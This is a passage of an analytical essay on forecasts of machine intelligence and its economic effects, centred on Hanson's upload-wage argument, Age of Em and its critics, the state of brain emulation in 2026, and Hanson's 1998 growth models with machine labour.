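Later researchers kept Moravec's method but treated its result as only part of the answer. In 2020 Joseph Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, reviewed several ways of estimating the brain's computing power, including scaling up from the retina. He judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second, ten times Moravec's figure, would be enough, given the right software. At the list price of the graphics card, that much processing costs about $20,000, or $5,000 a year on the earlier assumptions,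 so the higher estimate alone would not make a machine more expensive than a worker in a $40,000 job.

But a computer as fast as a brain can do nothing useful until it has learned something. If it learned at the same rate as a person, it would need about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to gain a young adult's experience. With Moravec's estimate for the brain, the total is

10¹⁴ operations a second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²³ operations

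OpenAI used about three times as many operations to train GPT-3, a language model it released in 2020. GPT-3 could write fluent text but could not do most jobs. Either the brain does more computing than Moravec thought, or it learns much more from each operation than GPT-3 did.

Moravec foresaw that training would be separate from use. In 1998 he suggested that factory computers with a thousand times a robot's power could do the learning and copy the results into every robot, so that each would be "born" fully educated. At a thousand times the speed, 32 years of learning takes 12 days. He did not work out the economic consequences. A $20 million computer that imitates one worker is a waste of money, but if $20 million of training produces a program that does the work of a million people, the training costs $20 per worker. AI companies therefore had good reason to train programs on the world's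 most expensive computers, which Moravec had expected to be reserved for problems that people could not solve.

Changes in spending weaken the link between the price of computing and the date of capable AI. Moravec noticed that from 1960 to 1990 the computing available to a typical AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS, because laboratories bought cheaper computers instead of faster ones. Since then, spending has risen sharply. If prices fall tenfold every five years, a company that spends a hundred times as much on training gets the same computing ten years sooner than one that waits for prices to fall.

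In 2020, Cotra based a forecast on how much computing it would take to train an AI able to transform the economy. The guesses she considered ranged from about 10²⁴ operations, for what a human brain does while growing up, to about 10⁴¹, for what all nervous systems have done in the history of evolution. If spending stays constant and the price of computing falls tenfold every five years, the larger amount becomes affordable 85 years after the smaller one.

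## Hanson's 1994 economy of uploaded workers

The estimates based on training assume that a machine has to learn its skills from scratch. An upload would already have them, because it would be a copy of the brain of someone who had spent decades learning. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) asked what would happen to wages if people could make such copies cheaply. He began the essay in his first year as a graduate student in economics, after nine years in AI research.

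### Copying a brain without understanding it

In 1978 Moravec had described a way to move a mind into a computer. A surgeon, probably a machine, opens the skull of a conscious patient and examines a clump of about 100 neurons. It writes a program that simulates the clump and connects the program to the rest of the brain. The patient holds a button that switches between the neurons and the program. If the patient notices no difference, the surgeon removes the neurons and starts on the next clump. By the end, the patient's whole mind is running on the computer, and the patient has been conscious throughout. Moravec put a nervous system with near-human intelligence at 100 billion neurons, or a billion clumps. At one clump a second, the operation would take about 32 years.

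Once on the computer, the patient could think a thousand times faster, keep backups and travel to the Moon by radio. The computer could also copy the mind into one or a thousand other machines. Moravec wanted to show how people might keep up with intelligent machines, and he did not ask how the copies would earn a living.

Merkle (1989), in *Large Scale Analysis of Neural Structures*, estimated the cost of mapping a brain. He proposed slicing it into 70,000 sections, each a thousandth of a millimetre thick, and scanning them for three years with 1,000 electron microscopes. The microscopes would cost $500 million. Analysing the images would cost $340 billion at the prices of the time, but he expected the price of computing to fall a hundredfold every decade, reducing this to $34 million after 20 years. He concluded that the project would cost less than $1 billion within 10 to 20 years. On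 his own figures, though, the computing would still cost $3.4 billion after 10 years, and the total would fall to $1 billion only after about 15. The map would show the connections between neurons, but Merkle said little about how to find out what each neuron does.

Hanson knew this work well. He had discussed uploads with Merkle and others, often on the Extropians mailing list, whose members expected technology to transform human life. Moravec and Vinge commented on drafts of his essay.

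Merkle had suggested that studying brains might lead to AI sooner than working out the principles of intelligence from scratch. Hanson's premise was that people might copy brains without learning those principles. A programmer can move a program to a new kind of computer without understanding what it does, as long as they know the language it is written in. An uploader would likewise need only a good model of how each small part of a brain responds to its neighbours, and a scan that recorded the state and connections of every part. The result would have to act like the original person. People might doubt that it felt anything, but an employer would care mainly about its work.

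Few employers would need uploads if AI came first, but if uploads came first, human skill would still be scarce and valuable when someone learned how to copy it.

### The contract lawyer

Hanson's main example is an upload who works as a contract lawyer. Somebody offers to pay for a copy of her, and she doesn't care whether there are more people like her. The original keeps her job, her spouse and her possessions, so the copy starts with nothing. She agrees if she thinks the copy would find its life worth living, which depends on whether it can earn enough to live on. If wages are high, the copy can even start in debt, borrowing the price of its own computer and repaying the loan from its earnings.

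Hanson put this in words, but it amounts to a simple condition. People will keep making copies as long as

wage ≥ living costs + yearly payment on the computer

Suppose clients spend a total of $100 million a year on contract lawyers, regardless of what each lawyer charges, so 1,000 lawyers earn $100,000 each. A copy needs $10,000 a year for electricity, repairs and the few comforts that make its life worth living. As in the earlier robot example, the computer lasts five years and the lender wants 5% interest, so the yearly payment is a quarter of the computer's price.

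| Price of the computer | Lowest wage a copy accepts | Lawyers employed |
|---|---|---|
| $400,000 | $110,000 | 1,000 (no copies) |
| $200,000 | $60,000 | 1,667 |
| $20,000 | $15,000 | 6,667 |
| $2,000 | $10,500 | 9,524 |

When the computer costs $200,000, the first copy earns $100,000 and has $40,000 left over. The second has slightly less, because each new copy lowers the wage slightly. Copying stops when the wage reaches $60,000. If all the original lawyers stay, 667 copies work beside them, and everybody earns 40% less. At a wage of $15,000, few human lawyers would stay, and nearly all of the 6,667 lawyers would be copies of one woman.

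Between the last two rows, the price of the computer falls by 90% but the wage falls by only 30%, because most of the cost is now the copy's own living expenses. From then on, the wage depends mainly on how much copies insist on having to live on. If another uploaded lawyer would be content with $3,000 a year instead of $10,000, her copies can work for $3,500, and 28,571 of them would take over the whole trade.

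The loans would be riskier than this suggests, because copies would repay them from wages, which fall as computers get cheaper. A copy who had borrowed $200,000 would still owe $50,000 a year after the wage had dropped to $15,000. If lenders expect the price of computers to fall tenfold every five years, they expect a computer to lose 37% of its value in the first year. They would want 37% of the loan repaid that year, plus 5% interest, for a total of $84,000. The copy would then need a wage of $94,000, and only about 64 copies would be worth making instead of 667, so the prospect of cheaper uploads would reduce the number made while they are still expensive.

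Copies could also enter trades that no upload had practised. If one copy spends three years learning patent law at $15,000 a year, and 1,000 copies of it then go to work, the training costs $45 per copy. Hanson compared this to software, which is expensive to write and cheap to duplicate. He expected uploads to charge more than their running costs at first to pay for the training.

### What supply and demand cannot settle

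If employers can hire any number of workers with a given skill for $15,000 a year, none will keep paying $100,000. This follows from supply and demand and applies equally to robots, but the $15,000 figure depends on other things.

For wages to fall, someone capable has to agree to be copied, and the copies have to compete with each other. Hanson specified in a footnote that there must be enough willing uploads to prevent a conspiracy to keep wages up. Suppose only one woman is willing, computers cost $20,000, and her copies act together as a family. They would maximize their total profit by stopping at about 1,600 copies, which would leave the wage at about $39,000 if the human lawyers stayed. A second willing family would have a reason to undercut them. Hanson expected some families to limit their numbers this way, particularly to recover the cost of training.

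Lenders also need some way to collect. If a copy could take the computer and refuse to pay, only uploads with savings could make copies, and wages would fall much more slowly. Hanson suggested that lenders might, if the law allowed it, refuse to lend to anyone whose copy had deliberately defaulted, or lend to a copy family as a whole.

Governments could limit the number of copies. If the law allowed 1,000 copies and all the human lawyers stayed, the wage would be $50,000, even though copies were willing to work for $15,000. A permit to make a copy would be worth the difference, $35,000 a year, and someone who made a copy illegally could gain the same amount.

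### Population growth and the selection of values

What happens to contract lawyers could happen in every trade that uploads can learn. In a mailing-list message of December 1999, *Re: Uploaded memories*, Hanson explained this by comparing how fast population and wealth can grow. For thousands of years the economy doubled about every 900 years. People could multiply much faster, so incomes stayed near subsistence. In the last few centuries the economy has doubled about every 15 years, faster than people can raise and train children, and incomes have risen. Factories could produce trained uploads much faster than children grow up. Even if the economy doubled every year, Hanson thought, copying could outpace it and incomes would fall back towards subsistence.

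If wealth doubled every year and the number of uploads doubled every month, then after six months 64 times as many uploads would share 1.4 times the wealth, and each would have about a forty-fifth of what it had before. In practice, copying would slow once wages fell to the lowest level that any capable upload would accept. After that, the population could grow only as fast as the economy.

Total wealth can rise throughout. When the wage is $3,500, 28,571 lawyers do nearly 29 times as much legal work as the original 1,000 did.

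Anders Sandberg, whose message Hanson was answering, doubted that copying would go so far. He thought most of the work of settling the solar system would be routine and need few uploads, while uploads doing more complex work would spread into many specialities with less competition. Hanson took this to mean that demand for intelligent labour would fall, which he considered unlikely. His 1994 essay better answers the point about specialities, since it argues that making a copy to learn a speciality is worthwhile if the speciality pays more than the copy's living costs, computer and training.

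Most people today would refuse to work for subsistence pay. Hanson expected this to matter little in the long run, because those who refused would not multiply. Suppose 999 uploads will copy themselves only if the wage is at least $10,500 a year, and one will do so for $3,500. Once the wage falls below $10,500, only that one's family grows. If the family doubles every month, it makes up half of all uploads after ten months and 99.9% after twenty. Almost all uploads then accept low wages, even though none of them has changed their mind.

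Selection of this kind takes many generations among humans, and children often reject their parents' values. A copy starts with exactly the same values as the original, and a generation of copies can last a few weeks. Investors would speed up the process by looking for capable people with the most extreme and pliable values, who would be the most likely to repay their loans.

Hanson expected selection to favor the families of uploads that earned the highest long-term return on their wealth, not to make uploads as poor as possible. Families that copied themselves recklessly would lose their money, and those too reluctant to copy themselves would become a shrinking share of the population. Successful families would still rest if rest made them more productive. For example, they would take an hour off if it cost $1 of computer time and added $2 to the next day's output.

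Attitudes to death would change as well. A copy might have a one in ten chance of earning 20 times its cost, but if it failed, it could not pay for its computer and would end. Many people would refuse such a venture. Others might regard the end of a recent copy as little worse than forgetting a party because they had been drunk. If their family made 100 such copies, about ten would succeed, and the family would double its money on average. Hanson therefore expected the second attitude to prevail.

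### Early uploads, delay and taxes

The first few people to upload might have a lasting advantage. If scanning a brain costs far more than copying an upload, employers will prefer to copy a worker they already know rather than pay to scan someone new. Hanson thought billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads might fill almost every kind of job.

Hanson argued that delay would make this inequality worse. Suppose the first uploaded lawyer has a year's head start and investors have $200 million to lend. If computers cost $200,000 each, that money pays for 1,000 copies before a rival appears. If politicians delay uploading until computers cost $2,000, it pays for 100,000. Hanson therefore preferred to speed up research on uploading. He also thought a delayed transition would be more sudden, and so more likely to cause conflict.

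But whether delay increases inequality depends on which technology is delayed. This argument assumes that computers improve during the delay while scanning does not. If scanners improved too, thousands of people might be able to upload in the first month, and nobody would have much of a head start.

Hanson thought taxes were better than bans, which would probably fail because some country would eventually allow uploading. Suppose computers cost $20,000, the 1,000 human lawyers retire, and 1,000 copies take their places. Clients still pay $100,000 a year for a lawyer, the government taxes each copy $85,000, and the copy keeps the $15,000 it needs. The government can use the tax to give every retired lawyer $85,000 a year. With a slightly lower tax, clients would gain too. Hanson said that uploads could make almost everyone better off in this sense. He noted that if each copy counts as a person,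 such a tax would take from the poor and give to the relatively rich.

A tax of this size conflicts with Hanson's advice on keeping the peace. He pointed out that short people do not rise up and kill tall people, partly because the two groups live together and some of them are friends. Violence is more common between groups that live apart. He therefore wanted uploads to live, work, lend and trade among ordinary people, and warned against treating them as property or taxing them especially heavily. A tax that takes 85% of uploads' earnings and pays it to people who don't work would give uploads a strong reason to resent the recipients.

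For people who never upload, the outcome depends mostly on what they own. Someone who earns $40,000 and gets another $5,000 from shares would have $50,000 a year if the wage disappeared and the share income rose tenfold, while someone with no shares would have nothing. Hanson advised people to buy shares and property in advance, or even to trade part of their future wages for shares. That advice is of little use to people with almost nothing to invest. In a 2006 email debate, the bioethicist James Hughes asked Hanson to consider the billions of people who live on a few dollars a day, and wanted a guaranteed basic income. Hanson replied that he was not opposed to redistribution, and that he was forecasting what would happen without much regulation because economists usually begin there.

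### Could the law keep wages up?

Hughes also wanted governments to limit copying and protect uploads at work. He suggested, for example, requiring every upload to spend at least 30% of its computing time on unpaid activities of its own. In the example with $20,000 computers, this would raise the cost of a full year's work from $15,000 to about $21,400.

Hanson's main reply was that a legal wage for uploads would be hard to enforce. If it costs $1 a year to run an upload but the legal wage is $100, an upload who needs 10,000 employees can pay them $1 million or secretly run 10,000 copies of himself for $10,000. The copies are unlikely to report him. To stop this, governments would have to inspect every computer in every country that could run an upload efficiently. Hughes agreed that this would require global governance, but thought better surveillance technology might make it affordable.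 Hanson doubted that any regulation could raise wages to more than ten times their unregulated level. A tax of $85,000 on a copy that costs $15,000 would be hard to enforce for the same reason.

Hughes and Hanson also disagreed about whom to help. Hughes wanted to redistribute from rich to poor, but Hanson questioned who counted as poor. The 28,571 copies who earn $3,500 each are very poor individually, but together their family earns $100 million a year. The retired lawyers each have more money than a copy, but they also need more to stay alive. A law that raised wages would prevent most of the copies from existing. Hanson counted this as a loss because he thought it good to create people whose lives are worth living, while Hughes thought that governments owed nothing to people who did not yet exist.

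### *The Age of Em*

In 2016 Hanson published a book about this economy, *The Age of Em*, in which "em" is short for emulation. The essay had explained why wages would fall, and the book described in detail how such workers might live. Hanson (2012) had presented an early version in a talk, *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*. In the talk, trillions of ems descend from a few hundred people whom employers have chosen from the world's seven billion. They do most of their work at virtual desks and choose how fast to run, at a cost roughly proportional to speed.

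Differences in speed would change how companies work. In a company of 341 people where every boss has four subordinates, the top 21 managers spend much of their time in meetings with each other. One em who ran 21 times as fast could do all their jobs. Fast ems would need to live close together, because signals travelling at the speed of light would seem slow to them. At 16 times human speed, they could hold a normal virtual meeting only with others within about 1,000 kilometres, so Hanson expected them to crowd into a few large cities.

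In one of Hanson's examples, a plumber likes to work only two hours a day. Each morning 1,000 copies of him start work, and each does a two-hour job. Then 999 of them end, and the last has the other 22 hours off. He remembers a life of leisure, though his copies spend about 99% of their combined time working. Without copying, someone who worked two hours a day would need 12 times as much computing as someone who never rested, for the same amount of work. Spread over 1,000 copies, the leisure adds only about 1%. So wages could fall close to the cost of the hardware even if workers insisted on plenty of free time, provided that 999 copies a day were willing to end.

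The economist Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's at George Mason University, listed ten criticisms of the book in a review for Econlib in June 2016. Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em* that six of them were mainly about his language. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em* he identified three as substantive. Two were about the workers, and the third was that hundreds of bottlenecks, from zoning laws to natural resources, would prevent the monthly doubling of the economy that the book assumed.

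Caplan asked why employers would copy people with ordinary human personalities when they could choose humble workaholics with almost no personal life. In another Econlib post, he wrote that if employers did this and treated the copies as slaves, at least 90% of the book's details would be wrong. This is a serious objection to the book's account of friendship, status and leisure among ems. It weakens the 1994 argument about wages much less, because that argument already predicted that selection would favour capable people who ask for little.

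Caplan also asked why the owners of ems would not use pain to make them work. Hanson had written in the book that employers today hardly ever use pain, which suggests it is a poor way to motivate skilled workers. Caplan replied that employers avoid it because free workers would quit, and that fear of execution had strongly motivated Stalin's nuclear scientists. In the comments on the review, Hanson said that owners might find ems hard to control, much as shareholders have limited control over the companies they own.

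Coercion would push wages down further. If $9,000 of the lawyer's $10,000 in living costs pays for comforts, an owner who can force her to work can withhold them, and a year of her labour on a $2,000 computer then costs $1,500 instead of $10,500. Labour would therefore still be cheap if the copies did not consent, but Hanson's reason for thinking them fortunate to exist would no longer hold. In 1994 he had already described how one stolen copy might become millions of slaves, and how someone might use drugs or torture to alter an upload's values, restarting from the same saved state after each failure. A copy that agrees to work after such treatment has not given meaningful consent.

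Caplan's last criticism concerned the safety of ordinary people. The book compared them to pensioners, whom workers do not rob, partly because doing so would threaten institutions that everyone relies on. Caplan pointed out that fast ems could experience thousands of years in one human year. If each generation of ems had a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, he put the chance of a seizure within one human year at about 40%, which implies roughly 100 generations. The calculation assumes that each generation's decision is independent. The risk would be much lower if it depended instead on slower events, such as a war or a change in the law. Caplan himself thought that ems, if anyone ever made them, would be too docile to be dangerous.

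Copies also might not compete as individuals. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman 2010) argued that selection would favour groups of related emulations whose members were ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. Such a group could limit its numbers much more reliably than the lawyer's family, and several such groups might agree to keep wages up. A group could also reward members who worked for nothing, and wages would then be a poor measure of how they lived.

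Later models formalized one part of Hanson's argument, that machines supply labour at the cost of their hardware. Hanson put it into equations in 1998, and in Restrepo's model a worker's long-run wage cannot exceed the value of the computing that would replace them. These models do not require copies to decide whether life is worth living. Hanson's arguments about the selection of values and the behaviour of copy families remained verbal. He cited a 1990 formal model by the economists Ingemar Hansson and Charles Stuart of how selection shapes people's preferences, but did not adapt it to uploads. Hanson recalled in 2006 that he had later tried some formal modelling in related areas, but found economists uninterested and was told that it would hurt his career.

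### Brain emulation in 2026

Nobody is close to uploading a person. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on the problem. Researchers have mapped all the connections in the brains of several adult fruit flies. But no one has recorded every signal from nearly all the neurons in any animal's brain at once, and a map of connections does not show how each neuron behaves, which Merkle said little about.

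*The Fly in the Machine* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected a model of a fruit fly's 139,255 neurons to a simulated body, which walked and groomed itself. The model cannot form memories, and an uploaded lawyer with the same defect could not learn anything about a new client.

Merkle's estimate of $1 billion was also too low. Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost of mapping a neuron at about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish, down from $16,500 for the first complete map of a worm's nervous system. At $100 each, mapping the 100 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $10 trillion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) shows the cost per neuron falling towards $1 by 2030, which would reduce the total to about $100 billion.

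Most of the expense is in paying people to correct the software's tracing of neurons through the images. *Building Brains on a Computer*, by Schons, cites a 2023 estimate for a mouse brain of $7–21 billion for these corrections and $200–300 million for taking the images. Merkle expected most of the expense to be elsewhere, because he thought that software for tracing neurons was almost within reach.

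Some researchers hope to avoid mapping every neuron. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train a model of the human brain on five years of new recordings, and doubts about whether it will work or be useful. Even if such a model succeeded, it might not be an upload. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish a simulation, which reproduces what a brain does, from an emulation, which does so through the same internal processes. A language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer well, but it would probably make up an answer if asked about a childhood memory that was not in the diary.

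Meanwhile, trained AI has advanced much faster. Hanson had compared two ways to get software with human abilities, designing it from scratch and copying a brain, and training turned out to be a third. Like uploading, training does not require developers to understand how the finished system thinks, but it also doesn't require them to scan anyone. They can copy a trained model as easily as an upload, so it can push a lawyer's wage towards the cost of hardware without any lawyer agreeing to be copied. Hanson came close to this idea in a 1994 footnote, where he wrote that existing computers might already be good enough to run a slow AI contract lawyer.

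## Hanson's 1998 growth model with machine labour

In his 1994 essay, Robin Hanson explained why uploads would drive wages down, but he gave no figures for how fast wages would fall or the economy would grow. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, a mailing-list message of 27 September, argued without a formal model that the slow increase in the number of workers held growth back. He wrote that uploads or AI would remove this limit, and growth would then depend on how fast workers became more productive, perhaps as fast as computers improved. He thought the argument might be worth formalising, and three days later he announced that he had done so in Hanson (1998), *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*.

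### How the price of a computer sets the wage

Hanson started from a standard production function:

Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

Y is output, A is the general level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers, and K is all other capital, including buildings, roads and people's education. Labour is the number of human workers plus machine workers. A machine worker is therefore a perfect substitute for a person, while an ordinary computer is a complement. Machine workers and ordinary computers have the same price, P, which falls steadily.

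Anyone who buys a computer wants to earn interest on the money and to make up for the computer's loss of value, so

yearly earnings of a computer = (interest rate + rate of price fall) × P

If the computer price P halves every two years, it falls at a rate of 34.7% a year. At 5% interest, a $1 million computer that can do the work of a person earning $40,000 a year would have to earn $397,000 a year to cover interest and its loss of value. Nobody uses it as a worker at that price, though companies may buy a few for jobs at which computers are exceptionally good. When the price reaches $100,000, the computer has to earn only $39,700 a year, and the first machine workers appear.

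From then on, wages follow the price of computers, because if workers earned more than ordinary computers, investors would build machine workers until the difference disappeared. This is the same condition as for copying the contract lawyer, except that it leaves out her living costs. Two years later, the computer costs $50,000 and the wage is about $20,000.

### From 4.3% to 45% a year

Let g be the growth rate of output, a that of general technology, n that of the human population, and p the rate at which computers get cheaper. Hanson assumed that the interest rate is constant whenever growth is steady. In that case other capital grows as fast as output, at g. The number of computers grows at g + p, because spending on them keeps pace with output and each dollar buys more of them. Labour grows at n while people do all the work, and at g + p once nearly all workers are machines. Putting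 these rates into the production function and solving for g gives

before machine workers: g = (a + αn + γp) ÷ (1 − β − γ)

with machine workers: g = (a + (α + γ)p) ÷ (1 − α − β − γ)

Hanson chose values he considered conservative. The exponents are α = 0.25, β = 0.5 and γ = 0.02, the population grows by 1.5% a year, technology improves by 1% a year, and P halves every two years. The first formula gives 2.07% ÷ 0.48, or 4.3%. The second gives 10.36% ÷ 0.23, or 45%.

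| | Before machine workers | With machine workers |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of output | 4.3% | 45% |
| Growth of wages | 2.8% | −35% |
| Growth of the workforce | 1.5% | 80% |
| Time for output to double | 16 years | 18 months |

Labour as a whole keeps earning a quarter of output, so with output rising at 45% a year and the wage falling at 35%, the workforce has to grow at 80%, the sum of the two rates. These are instantaneous rates. Over a full year they compound to a 57% rise in output, a 29% fall in wages and a 122% rise in the number of machine workers.

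The model's results depend heavily on the values chosen. When Hanson raised all three exponents by a fifth and lowered technology growth to keep the economy's initial growth rate the same, output with machine workers doubled in less than six months.

People can still become richer in this model if they own a constant fraction of the capital, including the machine workers or the debts those workers owe. In a version where people choose their hours, Hanson assumed that they find some fulfilment in work itself, so they work less when wages become negligible but don't stop.

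### Jobs that only people can do

Some customers may want a human to serve them, if only for the status. Hanson supposed that such jobs kept an exponent of 0.05 and machines took over the other 0.20. Output then grows 31% a year and doubles in 27 months instead of 18. If people keep spending the same share of their income on these services, wages rise about 30% a year in the long run.

Before that, wages would fall. While some people still do jobs that machines can do, everyone earns the machine wage, because people move to whichever job pays more. On Hanson's figures, and at a constant interest rate, everybody would move into the reserved jobs in about two years, and the wage would halve. It would then take another two and a half years to recover. This assumes that workers can change jobs immediately, for example from truck driver to waiter or nurse.

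### Learning by doing

So far technology improves at a fixed rate, however fast the economy grows. In another version, Hanson let general technology improve with all the output produced so far, and let computers get cheaper with all the computing used so far. He chose the strength of each effect to match the familiar 16-year doubling. With his values, growth is

g = αn ÷ (1 − β − 0.23 − γ ÷ (1 − 0.89))

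where α now covers only the jobs left to people and γ covers all the jobs that computers do. (One line of the derivation ties computer prices to the growth of output. The formula follows only if they depend on the growth of computing.)

Dividing γ by 0.11 multiplies it by about nine, so small changes have large effects. Moving jobs with an exponent of 0.009 from people to computers shortens the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. Without learning by doing, the same change shortens it only to 14 years. Moving an exponent of 0.01, or 4% of people's work, makes the formula's denominator negative. Growth then accelerates without limit, as in the equations for self-improving machines when the exponents add to more than one.

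Hanson used this version only as an illustration and went back to fixed rates of progress. Computers have probably taken over more than 4% of the work people did in 1998, and growth has not exploded, so the values he chose for learning are hard to defend.

### A continuum of jobs

In the simple model, computers become able to compete for every human job on the same day. Hanson's next version ranks jobs by how much better people are at them than computers. Computers do all the jobs below a certain border and people do all the jobs above it. At the border the two cost the same, so

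wage = human advantage in the border job × yearly cost of a machine worker

If a person does as much as three machines in the border job and a machine costs $10,000 a year, the wage is $30,000. As machines get cheaper, the border moves up the ranking.

This affects wages in two ways. Because all jobs are complements, better and cheaper work in the automated ones makes the others more valuable. But people who lose their jobs crowd into the ones that remain. The table shows the combined effect with Hanson's exponents, holding general technology, population and the interest rate constant. It covers two cases, in which people's advantage over computers is either nine or three times as large in a job three quarters of the way up the ranking as in a job one quarter of the way up.

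| Share of jobs done by machines | Wage, ninefold difference | Wage, threefold difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 25% | 1.15 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 1.25 | 0.95 |
| 75% | 1.19 | 0.79 |
| 90% | 0.92 | 0.56 |
| 99% | 0.35 | 0.21 |

In the ninefold case, machines raise wages until they do more than half of all jobs, so a worker who looked only at the past would see no cause for alarm. In the threefold case, machines hardly raise wages at all, so any early rise has to come from other technology. Hanson used a threefold difference to show how quickly the change could happen. If computer prices halve every two years and output per person grows by 22% a year, machines go from doing a quarter of jobs to doing three quarters in four years.

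The eventual fall in wages depends on a limit to people's advantage over machines. Hanson found that wages could keep rising if there were always jobs at the top of the ranking in which people were better by an ever larger factor. A third version of the model separated hardware from software and education, which did not change these results.

### Zeira's model of automation

Joseph Zeira's *Workers, machines, and economic growth* (1998) appeared in the Quarterly Journal of Economics that November. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, explain its simplest form. Output depends on many tasks. A worker does one unit of a task, and once somebody has automated the task, a unit of capital can do it instead. The exponent on capital is then the share of tasks that are automated, and

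growth of output per worker = growth of technology ÷ (1 − share automated)

If technology improves by 1% a year, output per worker grows by 1.5% when machines do a third of the tasks, 2% when they do half and 10% when they do nine tenths.

Looking back at the model twenty years later, Nakamura and Zeira emphasised in *Automation and Unemployment* (2018) that companies buy machines only where wages are high enough to make it worthwhile. Automation then raises wages in the remaining tasks, because people work with more capital, and the higher wages encourage further automation. In Hanson's model, automation advances because computers get cheaper, and machine workers can eventually push wages down, whereas Zeira's machines never compete for the tasks that people still have.

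Nakamura and Zeira also identified a weakness that the job continuum shares. As automation nears completion, labour's share of income falls towards zero, but in reality it had long stayed fairly close to two thirds. They fixed this by assuming that people keep inventing new tasks for human workers.

### Why wages fall when Simon's equation says they rise

Hanson's result seems to contradict Simon and a later theorem by Caselli and Manning. In Simon's equation, the price of a unit of output goes entirely to labour and capital, so at a constant interest rate the gains from automation must go to workers.

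Hanson's exponents add up to only 0.77. Of every $100 of output, $25 pays for labour, $50 for ordinary capital and $2 for computers, which leaves $23. Hanson did not say who receives it, but it presumably goes to the owners of a fixed factor, such as land, that he left out of the formula. Once machine workers arrive, cheaper labour and computers cut the cost of a unit of output by 9.4% a year, and better technology cuts it by another 1%. The fixed factor's income rises by 45% a year, and since it makes up 23% of the cost, this adds 10.4% and offsets both cuts. Wages can therefore fall while the interest rate stays constant, because the gains go to the owners of the fixed factor.

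If there were no fixed factor, and the three exponents were scaled up proportionally to add up to one, the denominator of the growth formula would be zero. There would be no steady growth, and both the interest rate and the growth rate would keep rising. Wages would still fall in the long run, by about 21% a year, because computer prices would fall faster than the interest rate rose. But this is the exception Simon allowed for, in which capital becomes expensive. Nilsson's workerless factories lowered wages in the same way.

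Hanson assumed diminishing returns to keep growth from accelerating without limit, and the assumption also determined who would gain from machine labour. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* criticises more recent forecasts for depending on whether the exponents that describe returns add up to slightly more or less than one. Economists can't measure these exponents precisely enough to tell which.

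### What explosive growth requires of investment

Three months before the machine-labour model, Hanson had been much more sceptical. Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, asked what any technology would have to do to make the whole economy grow as fast as computing. His answer begins with savers. People who expect to be much richer later want a high return before they will postpone spending. With ordinary preferences,

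interest rate = 3% + growth of consumption per person

The economy's growth rate equals the interest rate multiplied by the share of returns that investors reinvest. In 1995, consumption per person grew by about 2% a year and population by 1.4%. The interest rate was therefore 5%, and investors had to reinvest 68% of their returns to produce total growth of 3.4%. With the same population growth, reinvesting 90% gives growth of 14%, and reinvesting 97% gives 52%. Very fast growth therefore requires people to consume almost none of their investment returns, and to accept this because their consumption is rising so fast.

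Hanson estimated that the share had risen from 13% in 1750 to 34% in 1825, 50% in 1905 and 68% in 1995. If the trend continued, it would approach 100% around 2150, and technology, rather than people's patience, would then limit growth. The 1750 figure rests on data from only two countries.

A single invention could bring this forward only if it greatly raised the return on the worst project that anyone still chose to invest in, rather than improving projects that were already good. For example, a new kind of car might return 30% if every company waited ten years to develop it. But each company wants to be first, so one will start as soon as the expected return reaches the market rate of 5%, and the higher return is lost. The invention would also have to avoid bottlenecks. Hanson wrote that even if electricity cost almost nothing to generate, the economy would benefit only slightly at first,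 because customers pay mostly for delivery.

Hanson doubted that any one technology could meet these conditions quickly. Machine labour is the best candidate because nearly every project uses workers, but his later model left out the bottlenecks that had made him doubtful.

The savings formula also changes the later model's results. It gives an interest rate of 5.8% when total growth is 4.3%, and 46.5% when growth is 45%. Hanson held the rate constant within each period of steady growth, but it must jump between them. At the higher rate, a computer of a given price must earn twice as much a year, so the wage is twice as high. Wages therefore fall about two years later, but just as fast.

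### Past growth modes and the forecast for 2025

Hanson's other companion paper dealt with the historical record. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, 1998) summarised it for the mailing list in June. World economic history looked to Hanson like a sequence of exponential growth modes, with output doubling every 15 years in the latest one. If the pattern continued, the economy might switch within about 50 years to a mode with a doubling time between one month and four years.

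*On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) reports that Hanson treated world output as the sum of several parts, each of which had always grown at a constant rate. Suppose one part doubles every 900 years, and another, initially a thousandth as large, doubles every 15. The faster part makes up less than 4% of the total for the first 75 years, but overtakes the slower one after about 150. An observer would see a sudden revolution even though neither part's growth rate had changed.

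The doubling time fell from 900 years to 15, a sixtyfold speed-up. Another speed-up of that size would bring it to three months, which is inside Hanson's range. But the record contains only two transitions, to farming and to industry, so there is very little to extrapolate from.

In the machine-labour paper, Hanson cited a median prediction from this work that the economy would switch around 2025 to doubling every one or two years. He used it as a reason not to dismiss growth of 45%. He noted that Moravec and others expected cheap computers as powerful as the brain at about the same time. The hardware arrived on schedule by Moravec's measure of processing speed, but the predicted growth did not occur.

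Doubling every one or two years means growth of 41–100% a year. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) put world growth at 3.5% in 2025, and in October 2026 it forecast 3.1% for the year, as reported in ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). The IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* (2026) forecast 3.4% for 2027. At these rates, output takes 20 to 23 years to double, longer than the 15 years Hanson took as normal. ABC News reports that the AI boom is offsetting the damage from expensive oil and gas, which is a sizeable effect but far smaller than a new growth mode would produce.

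The switch is as likely to come after a median date as before it, and Hanson's 50 years run until 2048. A new growth mode could also have started without much effect on total growth. If an industry that makes up 1% of the world economy doubled every 18 months while everything else grew by 3% a year, total growth would be about 3.6%. The industry would be half the economy in less than 11 years. Current figures therefore rule out a completed switch and limit how large the new part can be, but they aren't enough to tell whether it exists.

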